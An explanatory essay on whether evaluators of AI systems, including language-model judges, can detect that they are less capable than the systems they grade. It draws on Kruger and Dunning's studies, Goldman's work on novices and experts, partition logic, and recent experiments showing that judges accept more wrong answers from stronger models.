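# Whether capability evaluators can detect that they are weaker than the systems they evaluate

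## The question and the ideas it needs

A chess player who keeps losing to the same opponent can tell that the opponent is stronger, even if she never understands the moves that beat her, because the rules decide who won. When a teacher marks a proof beyond her understanding, the result is only her own opinion. If she sees no mistake, she passes it, and her experience is the same whether the proof is sound or has a gap too subtle for her to notice.

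People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems work under both conditions. A capability evaluation is a test or set of tests meant to establish what an AI system can do. Developers and governments use these evaluations when they decide how to release or restrict a system. Some tests have outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs or crashes. Many others need an evaluator, which is a person, organisation or model that reads the evaluated system's answers and decides whether they are right. A language model that does this job is called a judge. The evaluator's conclusion, about one answer or a whole ability, is its verdict. As AI systems improve, the evaluator may be less able than the evaluated system at the tasks it is judging.

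An evaluator's relative competence is how her ability at a set of tasks compares with that of the system she evaluates. It depends on the tasks, since she can be better than the system at contract law and worse at algebra. The question is whether she can observe anything that would tend to differ depending on which of the two is more able. One candidate is her own sense of how well she is doing, but it is a doubtful one because people often misjudge their own skill.

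### Three ways of being weaker

An evaluator may be worse than the system at producing right answers. It may be worse at judging, which means telling right answers from wrong ones when someone else supplies them. Or it may be coarser, meaning that it draws fewer distinctions and cannot tell apart some things that the system can.

To measure how well an evaluator judges answers, we need the ground truth. This is the correct answer, established independently of the evaluator's opinion, for instance by a calculation or an experiment. Suppose an evaluator marks ten answers and gives its confidence in each verdict.

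| Answer | Ground truth | Verdict | Stated confidence | Verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | pass | 90% | yes |
| 2 | right | pass | 90% | yes |
| 3 | right | pass | 90% | yes |
| 4 | right | pass | 60% | yes |
| 5 | right | pass | 60% | yes |
| 6 | right | fail | 60% | no |
| 7 | wrong | pass | 90% | no |
| 8 | wrong | pass | 90% | no |
| 9 | wrong | pass | 60% | no |
| 10 | wrong | fail | 60% | yes |

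The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that the evaluator passes, here five out of six, or 83%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, here three out of four, or 75%. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a paper on language models as checkers, reports a true positive rate, which is another name for the true acceptance rate, and a true negative rate, which is one minus the false acceptance rate.

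We need both rates to describe an evaluator. The evaluator above gets six of its ten verdicts right, but so would one that passed every answer without reading it. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) score judges by F1, the harmonic mean of the true acceptance rate and the share of passed answers that are right. On the same ten answers, the evaluator has an F1 of 0.71, and the one that passes everything has an F1 of 0.75. This matters in practice because lenient judges are common. All eleven judges that Lin and colleagues tested passed more answers than were right, with an average excess between 11 and 22 percentage points.

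Calibration is how closely an evaluator's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The evaluator in the table gave five verdicts with 60% confidence, and three were correct, which is perfect calibration. It gave another five with 90% confidence, and three of those were also correct, so it was overconfident there. An evaluator can be well calibrated without being skilled. If it tosses a coin for every verdict and always states 50% confidence, it is well calibrated, but its verdicts are useless.

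The evaluator can fill in only the verdict and confidence columns. Without the ground truth, it can see only that it has passed eight answers in ten, which is also what a first-rate evaluator would record for a system that gets eight in ten right.

### Why producing and judging can come apart

Plenty of people judge work they could not do. The sociologist Harry Collins calls one version of this interactional expertise. *Defending Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains it as fluency in an expert community's language without taking part in its practical work. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on his work, gives the example of an architect who can recommend tiles but has never done any tiling. It also helps that checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

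The evidence for language models is mixed. Lin and colleagues had models answer questions from 21 tasks and mark other models' answers to the same questions. Models that answered better overall were usually better judges overall. But on individual questions, answering correctly was only weakly correlated with judging correctly, mainly because the judges were so sensitive to the answer they were marking. Most judged more accurately when that answer was right, whether or not they had answered the question correctly themselves.

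*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models trained to compare pairs of answers, reports much the same pattern. Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges on average, yet the models picked the worse of two answers on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve themselves. When the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt, every model's judging accuracy rose to around 95%.

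So being worse at producing does not entail being worse at judging. But these results give only limited reason to think that a weak evaluator can judge well. Sun and colleagues found able solvers that judge badly, whereas a weak evaluator would need to judge well despite being a poor solver. The jump to 95% also suggests that much of the judges' error comes from not knowing the answer. And Lin and colleagues used relatively strong models to judge answers from relatively weak ones, the opposite of the case at issue here.

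### Situations that look the same

The idea of a coarser evaluator needs a small piece of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces it with Zoe, who wants to know what is in her yard. There may be a hen or not, and a dog or not, which makes four possible situations: both animals, only the hen, only the dog, neither. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it. She can therefore tell the two situations with a hen from the two without, and can tell nothing further apart. Her four situations fall into two groups:

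- both animals; only the hen
- only the dog; neither animal

A division of this kind is called a partition. Zoe knows something when it is true in every situation in the group she is in. If only the hen is there, Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. Similarly, the teacher knows that the proof is neatly set out but not whether it has a gap.

Someone looking through the window can tell all four situations apart. He draws every distinction Zoe draws and more, so he is sharper than Zoe and she is coarser than he is. A deaf neighbour who can see only the kennel can tell whether there is a dog but nothing about hens, and he is neither sharper nor coarser than Zoe. Two partitions are often neither sharper nor coarser than each other, and Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theory of AI evaluation built on partitions, expects this to be the usual case. The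 question of which of the two is weaker, in this sense, may therefore have no answer. *Comparing Knowledge* (2025), a paper on the logic of groups, uses a related comparison in which one group knows at least as much as another if it knows everything the other knows.

Mahran applies partitions to inputs, such as questions and answers, instead of whole situations. Two inputs belong to the same group when the agent cannot tell them apart, so it must respond to both in the same way. This links coarseness to the acceptance rates. If an evaluator cannot tell a right answer to a question from a wrong one, it gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them.

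The converse is false, because an evaluator can be coarser than the system and still mark without error if the distinctions it misses don't affect which answers are right. A fine partition also doesn't guarantee ability. In Mahran's example, a system that only copies its input separates every input from every other but need not understand any of them.

Zoe also knows that she knows about the hen and that she does not know about the dog. Logicians generalize this with two assumptions. Positive introspection is the assumption that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and negative introspection is the assumption that whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it. Partitions build in both, because Zoe knows exactly the same things in every situation within a group.

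That is a strong idealisation. If the teacher knew that she could not tell whether the proof had a gap, she could pass it to a colleague. The problem arises when she does not know even that. This is called second-order ignorance, and a partition model cannot represent it. Standard models also fix the list of relevant facts in advance, so they leave out the possibility that Zoe has never thought of dogs.

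### From Socrates to Goldman

The problem of testing someone who may know more than the tester is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927). Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates doubts that this knowledge would be much use (170a to 171c). He argues that we know health by medicine and building by the builder's art, so a person who had only the knowledge of knowledge would know that he knew something but not what it was.

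Socrates then turns to the examination of other people. To find out whether a man is really a doctor, the examiner has to consider how he deals with health and disease, and ask whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Nobody can judge either without medical knowledge, so only a doctor can tell a doctor from an impostor, and other craftsmen can likewise recognise only those who share their craft.

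The doubtful step is the claim that an examiner must understand a treatment to assess it. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites the passage and points out that an untrained person can watch a treatment and see that the patient recovers faster than untreated patients. Socrates' argument is stronger in the fields that *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020) calls cognitive islands, where it takes expertise to evaluate experts. A field is an island when outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it has no link to another field that has one.

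Goldman's own problem is that of a novice who hears two experts disagree and has to decide which to trust. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might have:

- the arguments that the experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

Goldman's novice knows he is a novice, so he sets aside his own opinion on the disputed matter. The evaluator of an AI system instead grades answers by its own opinion, and the question is whether it is entitled to. Goldman's evidence helps here only if it can be used to compare the evaluator with the system, rather than one expert with another. It then becomes higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own judgement is rather than about the matter judged.

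An evaluator can easily get arguments from a language model, which will explain its answers at any length. Goldman notes that a novice usually cannot check an expert's premises, and suggests judging expertise indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a reply, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise. Similarly, an evaluator that kept meeting rebuttals it could not answer would have a reason, though a weak one, to suspect that it was outclassed. As Goldman warns, quick and smooth replies may come from polish, and language models produce fluent text easily.

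Agreement is cheap to collect too, because one can put the same answer to many judges. What it is worth depends on how independent they are, as Goldman shows with a short calculation. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that an answer is right, $X$ the event that one judge passes it, and $Y$ the event that another judge does. The two passes together multiply the odds in favour of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}.$$

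The left-hand fraction is the first judge's true acceptance rate divided by its false acceptance rate. The evaluator in the table has a ratio of 0.83 to 0.75, about 1.11, so a pass from it hardly changes the odds. The right-hand fraction measures what the second judge adds. If that judge always follows the first, it passes the answer whether or not $H$ is true, so the fraction equals one and the agreement adds nothing. The same holds if it follows the first only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as it does so equally often when the answer is right and when it is wrong. Agreement between language models may have this problem. Mahran cites a finding by Goel and colleagues (2025) that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

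An AI judge's appraisals and credentials are its benchmark scores and leaderboard rankings. These are evidence, but often of how well the model produces answers rather than how well it judges them. Lin and colleagues note that people often choose judges by how well the models answer questions, assuming that a model that answers well also judges well. A credential also depends on the competence of whoever awarded it, so the same problem arises for them.

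Interests and biases are mostly evidence about honesty. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. An evaluator can likewise ask who gains from a test result, for example when a developer grades its own system. The answer may be a reason to discount a claim, but it does not show whether the evaluator is weaker than the system.

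Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about who is an expert. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody in the street there will be able to say on the day. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such questions right can infer that this person has expertise the novice lacks. An evaluator of AI systems can use the same method when outcomes become clear afterwards, such as whether code runs, a forecast comes true or a repair works. It can also write down its own answers beforehand and compare its record with the system's on the same questions to measure which is better at producing answers. If it also records its verdicts on the system's answers before the outcomes are known, it can calculate its own acceptance rates. These methods require questions whose outcomes an outsider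 can recognise, and enough time to wait for those outcomes. They also require access to the record, and Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often the expert witnesses have been right before.

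## How well people and language models judge their own ability

The easiest evidence for an evaluator to get about its relative competence is its own impression of how well it is doing, which requires no ground truth. But this impression helps only if weaker evaluators tend to be less confident than stronger ones. Psychologists have long measured whether this is true of people, and researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

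### Four tests at Cornell

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave Cornell University students four tests and asked them how well they had done. On the first, students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how closely they agreed with professional comedians. The second and third had 20 questions each, on logical reasoning and English grammar. The fourth had ten puzzles in which students had to say which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other."

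The students also guessed their percentile, the percentage of other students they had outperformed. The table shows how the worst-scoring quarter did on each test.

| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile | Guessed percentile for ability | Actual score | Guessed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
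| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 55 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The best-scoring quarter guessed too low. Their grammar results put them at the 89th percentile, and they guessed the 70th.

For an evaluator, the similarity between the two groups' guesses matters more than the size of these errors. On the logic test, the weakest students guessed on average that they had answered 14.2 questions correctly, and the strongest guessed 14.0, although the strongest had answered 16.9. A student who believed she had 14 right could not tell from this which group she was in. Guesses were least informative on the logic test. On the grammar test and the card puzzles, guessed and actual scores had a correlation of about 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so a guess gave some information about a student's score but could still be far off.

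Experiments described in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) suggest that weak students don't overrate themselves merely because they dislike admitting the truth. In one, researchers offered students $30 for guessing their score on a logic quiz to within 5% and $100 for guessing it exactly. Their guesses were no more accurate than those of students who were offered nothing, and nobody won the $100. In another, Ferraro (2010) sold students insurance before an exam. For 10 exam points, they could buy a policy that paid 20 points if they finished in the bottom half. For 4 points, they could buy one that paid 8 if they finished between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The first policy covered twice as many people and paid more, yet twice as many students bought the second. More than 80% of those who bought the second policy finished in the bottom half.

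### Grading other people's papers

An evaluator of AI systems reads the answers of a system that may be better than it is, whereas these students guessed without seeing anyone else's answers. Kruger and Dunning tested whether seeing other people's answers helps. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, they brought back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each student received five tests completed by other students and estimated how many of the 20 questions were answered correctly on each.

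The scores on the five papers had the same average and spread as the whole class's scores, and the researchers told the students so. The class average was 13.3 and the bottom quarter's was 9.2, so the weak students were reading work that scored on average about four points higher than their own. A student who marked the papers accurately could have estimated the class average well and compared it with their own score. Each student then looked at their own test again and guessed their percentile a second time.

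The weak students were worse graders. For each student, Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between the marks that the student gave and the true scores. It averaged 0.37 in the bottom quarter and 0.66 in the top quarter. The weak students' marks were off by a total of 17.4 points over the five papers, or about 3.5 points a paper, against 1.8 for the strong students. So the weak students had some ability to tell better papers from worse ones, but not enough to correct their view of themselves:

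| Group and guess | Percentile guessed before grading | Percentile guessed after grading |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter, grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| Bottom quarter, rank on the test | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| Top quarter, grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| Top quarter, rank on the test | 69.5 | 79.7 |

Both changes were statistically significant in the top quarter, but neither was in the bottom quarter. Kruger and Dunning think the strong students had assumed that other people found the test as easy as they did, and learned otherwise from reading other students' papers. The weak students had the same opportunity, but their guesses did not become more accurate. The average guess about rank on the test rose in both groups, so an evaluator who felt reassured about their own ability after reading a system's answers could belong to either.

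This was a small experiment on one subject, but a study in medicine found a similar result. Dunning describes a study by Hodges and colleagues (2001) in which medical students watched videotapes of other students interviewing patients. The best students then raised their ratings of their own interviewing, bringing them closer to their supervisors' assessments, while the worst students did not change theirs.

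Neither experiment quite matches the case that matters for AI. The grammar papers came from the full range of the class, so a weak student probably saw some poor work among the good. If a system is far stronger than its evaluator, nearly all its answers might be better than the evaluator's own. That could make the difference easier to notice, or it could leave the evaluator without the weaker answers that would have shown, by contrast, what good work looks like.

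### The double burden

Kruger and Dunning explain their results by what Dunning calls a double burden. Writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as recognising one, so a person without that knowledge makes mistakes and cannot see them. People choose the answers that look best to them, so when a weak student looks back over an exam, their answers seem sensible.

Dunning and his colleague Deanna Caputo studied another reason people miss their own failings, which is that they don't know what they have overlooked. They gave people three puzzles, with three minutes each to find English words in a grid of letters. On average, players thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154. Their guesses did not correlate significantly with the number they had missed. Players who found more words rated themselves higher, but the number they missed affected their ratings only after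 the researchers revealed it, and the ratings then fell.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to an evaluator's work, they asked psychology graduate students across the United States to criticise the methods of four studies, after planting more flaws in some versions than in others. The number of flaws the students overlooked had no effect on how they rated their own performance. When they learned what they had missed, they lowered their opinion of their methodological skills, except for those they used in their own research. Someone checking an AI system's proof is in the same position, because she doesn't know how many errors she has missed.

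*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) extends the argument to judgements of other people, using the term "flawed evaluator". Most people who assess expertise have gaps in their own, and Dunning concludes that they overlook incompetence in themselves and fail to recognise genius and superior ideas in others. He therefore expects organisations to have trouble identifying their most expert members.

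An extreme case shows how this could happen. Suppose a student has 9 of 20 answers right and marks every other paper by comparing it with his own. He gives a perfect paper 9 out of 20, because it agrees with his on only 9 questions, but he would give 20 to a paper that repeated all his answers, including the 11 wrong ones. Real graders are less rigid, since they may recognise a better answer when they see it. The grammar experiment supports the claim that weaker graders mark less accurately. But it gives the size of their errors over all five papers, so it doesn't show whether they did worst on the best papers, which is the part of Dunning's argument that matters most here.

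Kruger and Dunning limit their claim in two ways. First, they apply it to fields such as grammar and logic, where knowing what is right and being able to do it are nearly the same skill. A golfer, by contrast, may understand the game very well and still play badly, and he can hardly avoid knowing it when he sees his ball land off the fairway. Similarly, an art appraiser can judge fine calligraphy and know that she could never produce it. Second, they think a person has to know enough to come up with a plausible answer before becoming overconfident. Most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs, for example. If that holds for evaluators too, they are more likely to be overconfident in subjects they partly know than in those they know nothing about.

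### Is the effect only statistical?

Few of the critics dispute the numbers in these studies. They dispute whether the numbers show that weak performers know themselves any less well than strong ones do. Suppose that every student guesses by the same rule. If $p$ is a student's actual percentile and $g$ the guess, let

$$g = 65 + 0.2\,(p-50) + \text{random error}.$$

The 65 represents a general belief that one is better than average, and the 0.2 means that guesses depend only weakly on the actual percentile. In the bottom quarter, the actual percentile averages 12.5, so the average guess of 57.5 is 45 points too high. In the top quarter, the actual percentile averages 87.5, so the average guess of 72.5 is 15 points too low. This looks a lot like Kruger and Dunning's data, even though weak and strong students in this example have exactly the same insight into themselves.

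The weak relation between guess and truth produces regression to the mean, meaning that people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Kruger and Dunning knew this, but replied that regression alone would make the two ends about equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as their top quarter. They are right about regression alone. If the guess were 50 instead of 65, both groups would be wrong by 30 points. But people's belief that they are better than average changes the errors to 45 points for the bottom quarter and 15 for the top, so the unequal errors do not rule out the statistical explanation.

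Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) took the objection further. They suggested that people guess that they rank high when a task seems easy and low when it seems hard. Weak performers would then be roughly right about their rank on a hard task, while strong performers would be badly wrong. Their three studies, which mostly used trivia questions, largely supported this. Dunning replies that trivia is a poor test because people can often tell that they don't know an answer. The participants did tend to rate themselves below average on all the tasks, which is unusual in this research.

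Scientific American objects instead that comparing students with their peers grossly exaggerates how much the bottom quarter overestimates itself. Dunning's answer to objections about percentiles is that weak performers also overestimate their raw scores, by nearly 30% in one university exam. This does little to answer the objections, because the lowest scorers will also overestimate their scores if everyone guesses roughly the same one. The guesses of 14.2 and 14.0 on the logic test are an example.

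Dunning also argues that calling the effect regression only relabels it, because someone still has to explain why people's guesses track the truth so weakly. He reports that the overestimate hardly shrank when researchers corrected for the unreliability of the tests. That correction addresses one possible cause, that a noisy test mismeasures people's ability. It doesn't affect the rule above, where the weak relationship comes from the guesses.

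To separate the two explanations, we need to know whether weak performers are worse at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. Kruger and Dunning tried to measure this by asking students to mark each of their own card puzzle answers right or wrong. Untrained students in the bottom quarter judged only 3.5 of their 10 answers correctly on average. But this measure depends heavily on the student's puzzle score. Everyone in the top quarter got all ten answers right, so a student there who marked every answer right without thinking would have judged all ten correctly. In the bottom quarter nearly every answer was wrong, so the number a student judged correctly was close to the number he marked wrong.

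The better evidence comes from the training that half of the students received before marking their own papers. They spent about ten minutes on a packet that explained how to solve such puzzles, while the others did an unrelated task. Among the weakest students, those who had the training correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong for 9.3 of their 10 answers. Their average estimate of how many they had got right fell from 5.3 before the training to 1.0 after it. Those without the training looked through their papers again and raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

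Neither regression to the mean nor a general belief in being above average predicts this change, since the papers and the students were the same as before. The change suggests that the students had not seen their errors because they did not know how to solve the puzzles. The experiment is less useful as a guide for evaluators, because it gave the students insight into their weakness by removing it, and a weakness that ten minutes of teaching could remove would not be much of a problem for an evaluator.

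The statistical argument and the double burden both imply that a person's impression of her own skill is poor evidence of her rank. If everyone guesses by the same rule, a weak evaluator's impression is as informative as a strong one's, but if the double burden is real, it is least informative for weak evaluators, who most need it. The training result is a reason to take the double burden seriously, at least for tasks with a method that people either know or don't.

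### Language models predicting their own success

Language models make larger experiments easy, because a researcher can give the same model a thousand tasks and check each result by running the code. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python programming tasks. They asked each model for the probability that it would solve each task in one attempt, and separately had it attempt the task. They turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate.

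They measured overconfidence and discrimination. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate the tasks the model can solve from those it can't. It is expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen task the model solved had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen task it failed, so guessing gives 0.5. A model can discriminate perfectly and still be very overconfident about its failures, for example if it predicts a 90% chance of success on every task it solves and 85% on every task it fails.

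Every model was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better at judging themselves. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and seemed to discriminate better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models also discriminated less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

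In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model could decline any contract and see the results of its earlier ones. The contracts mixed tasks that all the models had solved with tasks that all had failed, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

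Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed and earned close to nothing. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time. Where profits rose, it was mainly because the model accepted fewer contracts, and it improved little at telling which ones it could complete. An evaluator could respond to bad results in the same way, by failing more answers without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

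In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their own performance better as they work. They gave ten models 499 tasks that involved repairing real software, with up to 70 steps each, and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT 4o became substantially less so. After reviewing their finished solutions, only four of the ten models could tell success from failure significantly better than they had at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The untrained Cornell students had also become slightly more confident after rereading their papers.

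Barkan and colleagues also found that, in the contract experiment, the models' decisions to accept or decline largely followed a cut-off on the probabilities they had stated, so the poor decisions came mostly from poor estimates. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The trend among the Claude models leaves open the possibility that later ones do better.

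Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their answers from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task had taken and the model's ability to do it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best scale for each model improved discrimination over confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on task difficulty and model type. Effort ratings were also less over-optimistic. They worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings were more useful when the model had to recall facts.

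A model's reports contain somewhat more information about its errors than its stated confidence alone does. Part of this gain comes from selection, because the comparison is between confidence and whichever scale turned out best. Converting an effort rating of 7 into a probability of error also requires testing the model on questions whose correct answers are known. A simple average of all seven ratings predicted failure worse than confidence did, but methods that learned from known results how to weight the ratings did better.

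### The same record in other hands

If a model's impression of itself is unreliable, it could consult its past results instead. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how much this helps, using nine evaluations of twelve models, or versions of models, from six developers. Most of the evaluations measured conduct, such as whether a model lies under pressure. One measured competence, as the share of multiple-choice questions a model answered correctly in each of 57 subjects.

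The researchers then either asked the model to predict its own results, with or without its record on other parts of the same evaluation, or gave that record to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which made predictions as an outside analyst. They scored each method by the correlation between its predictions and the actual results.

| Basis of the prediction | Average over the evaluations | Competence only |
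|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Model asked about itself, given its own record | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Outside analyst given the same record | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Model shown the exact questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Model shown the exact questions, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' average measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

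The record helped, but the analyst made better use of it than the model it described, by about 0.10 on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). Models predicted their own results no better from their own records than from another model's. It also made little difference whether a question was about the model itself or about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe themselves from a general theory of AI assistants. On the four evaluations where the comparison was possible, frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did not predict their own results significantly better than smaller models did.

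These results are weaker evidence about models' knowledge of their own competence than about their knowledge of their own conduct. Models largely find the same subjects hard, which is why the other models' results alone gave a correlation of 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to the individual model. Special self-knowledge could therefore have added very little, so failing to find it is weak evidence that models lack it. An evaluator's track record is still useful for judging its ability, but someone else can interpret that record at least as well as the evaluator can.

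### One's own score and one's rank

An evaluator may know its own score and still misjudge its rank, because rank also depends on the score of whoever it is compared with. The Cornell logic students guessed on average that they had answered 13.3 questions correctly, close to the true average of 12.9. But they placed themselves on average at the 61st percentile, when the true average has to be the 50th.

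Dunning reports an analysis by Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) that separates students' errors about their own scores from their errors about the average score. Using data from several experiments, they estimated how students combined the two beliefs into a percentile, then calculated what each group would have guessed if it had known one of the true scores. Students in the bottom quarter overestimated their percentile by 45 points. Knowing their own score would have reduced the error to 15 points, but knowing the average score would have increased it to 50, because they had overestimated the other students as well. Students in the top quarter underestimated their percentile by 14 points. Knowing their own score would have reduced the error to 9 points, and knowing the average score would have reduced it to 8.

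If this carries over to AI evaluation, a weak evaluator should first find out its own score. The calculation is statistical, but the card puzzles give it some support. After training, the weakest students knew they had solved hardly any puzzles, and they lowered their guess about their rank on the test from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. The new guess was much closer to their actual rank, around the 13th percentile, but still well above it.

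The experiments on language models mostly concern the model's own score. Barkan and colleagues asked models whether they would solve a task, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked them to rate their own work. Neither question required them to assess any other system. The correlations in *Strangers to Themselves* also don't measure whether a model knows how it ranks against other systems. Adding 20 points to a model's prediction in every subject would leave the correlation unchanged, and a model could know exactly which subjects it was worst at without knowing that another system beat it in all of them.

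Blandfort and Pawar found that, on the competence evaluation, models predicted higher scores when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general. This resembles people's tendency to believe they are better than average. It is not clearly a mistake, because some of the models may well be better than what they consider a typical capable agent. To show that a model misjudges its rank relative to another system, an experiment would have to name that system and compare the model's predictions with both systems' results.

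An overconfident evaluator can still rank itself and the system correctly. If it overestimates both scores by 15 points, for example, the errors cancel. They do not cancel if the evaluator grades the system's answers against its own, because it then marks the system wrong on every question that only the system gets right.

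## How judges do when the answers come from a stronger system

Several experiments have found that language models judging stronger systems are more often too generous than too harsh, and that they accept a larger share of wrong answers as the systems improve. Judges are sometimes too harsh when they grade a stronger system's answers against their own.

### Fifteen models marking one another

The most direct evidence comes from *Variation in Verification*, which used GPT-4o and 14 open models ranging in size from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every model made 64 attempts at each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. All of them had known answers, so the researchers measured a model's strength by the share of its attempts that were right, and a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models on it.

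Each model then judged answers from all 15 models, including its own. For each model and problem, the researchers drew eight of the 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The judge saw the problem and the answer but not the correct solution. It reasoned in writing and then marked the answer correct or incorrect.

Strong models make most of their mistakes on hard problems, which could have distorted the comparison. So the researchers compared wrong answers only on problems that every model got wrong at least once, and right answers only on problems that every model got right at least once.

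Most judges accepted more than 70% of right answers whichever model wrote them, and nearly all of those from the strongest models. The share of wrong answers they accepted varied much more from model to model. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is better at mathematics than Qwen2.5-72B. It answered about 60% of one set of hard problems correctly, compared with about 40% for Qwen2.5-72B.

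The same pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly all the judges. It also held for two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, for a larger judge with 235 billion parameters, and when the researchers reworded the instructions. Since strong judges showed it as well as weak ones, a judge doesn't have to be weaker than a system to accept many of its wrong answers. So even a judge that knew its own false acceptance rate could not tell from that alone whether it was weaker than the system.

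Judges rejected more right answers as problems got harder, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no consistent trend. The reason seems to be that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are judging. On hard problems, in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a right answer, its own solution contained a mistake.

This habit can make a judge worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer because none matches its own. It also accepts any wrong answer that matches its own, which is half of them if the system's mistakes are random. *Variation in Verification* offers this as the reason judges did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning questions.

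Stronger judges did better, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problems. The researchers scored each judge by averaging the share of right answers it passed and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores rose steadily with the judges' ability to solve the problems on mathematics of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 0.65 on hard problems. The two Qwen models above got almost the same score when judging answers to hard problems, even though one could solve many more problems than the other.

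The researchers also compared GPT-4o with a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They used each judge to filter a system's answers, keeping only those it passed, and measured how much the share of correct answers rose. Among the models tested, GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the systems being judged became stronger. With strong systems, neither judge raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points.

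### Why the mistakes of strong systems pass

Weak models' wrong solutions often contradict themselves or contain arithmetic errors, which a judge can spot without knowing the answer. In the examples the researchers examined, strong models instead made a mistake early on, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A judge that checks whether each line follows from the last will find little to object to in these solutions.

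To test this explanation on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and solutions that never reached a final answer. The stronger the model, the smaller the share of its wrong answers that contained any of these errors.

That result fits the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is itself a language model judging other models, some of them strong. If judges generally miss more of strong models' errors, GPT-4.1-mini may have missed more of their surface errors too, which would make the decline look steeper than it is.

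Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the main result. When the key is wrong, a correct answer can count as an error, and a judge that accepts it appears to have been fooled. This would raise the apparent false acceptance rate most for strong models, because a weak model's supposed errors are more likely to be real. Key errors could explain part of the change from 32% to 83%, but to explain all of it they would have to be common among the strong models' supposed errors.

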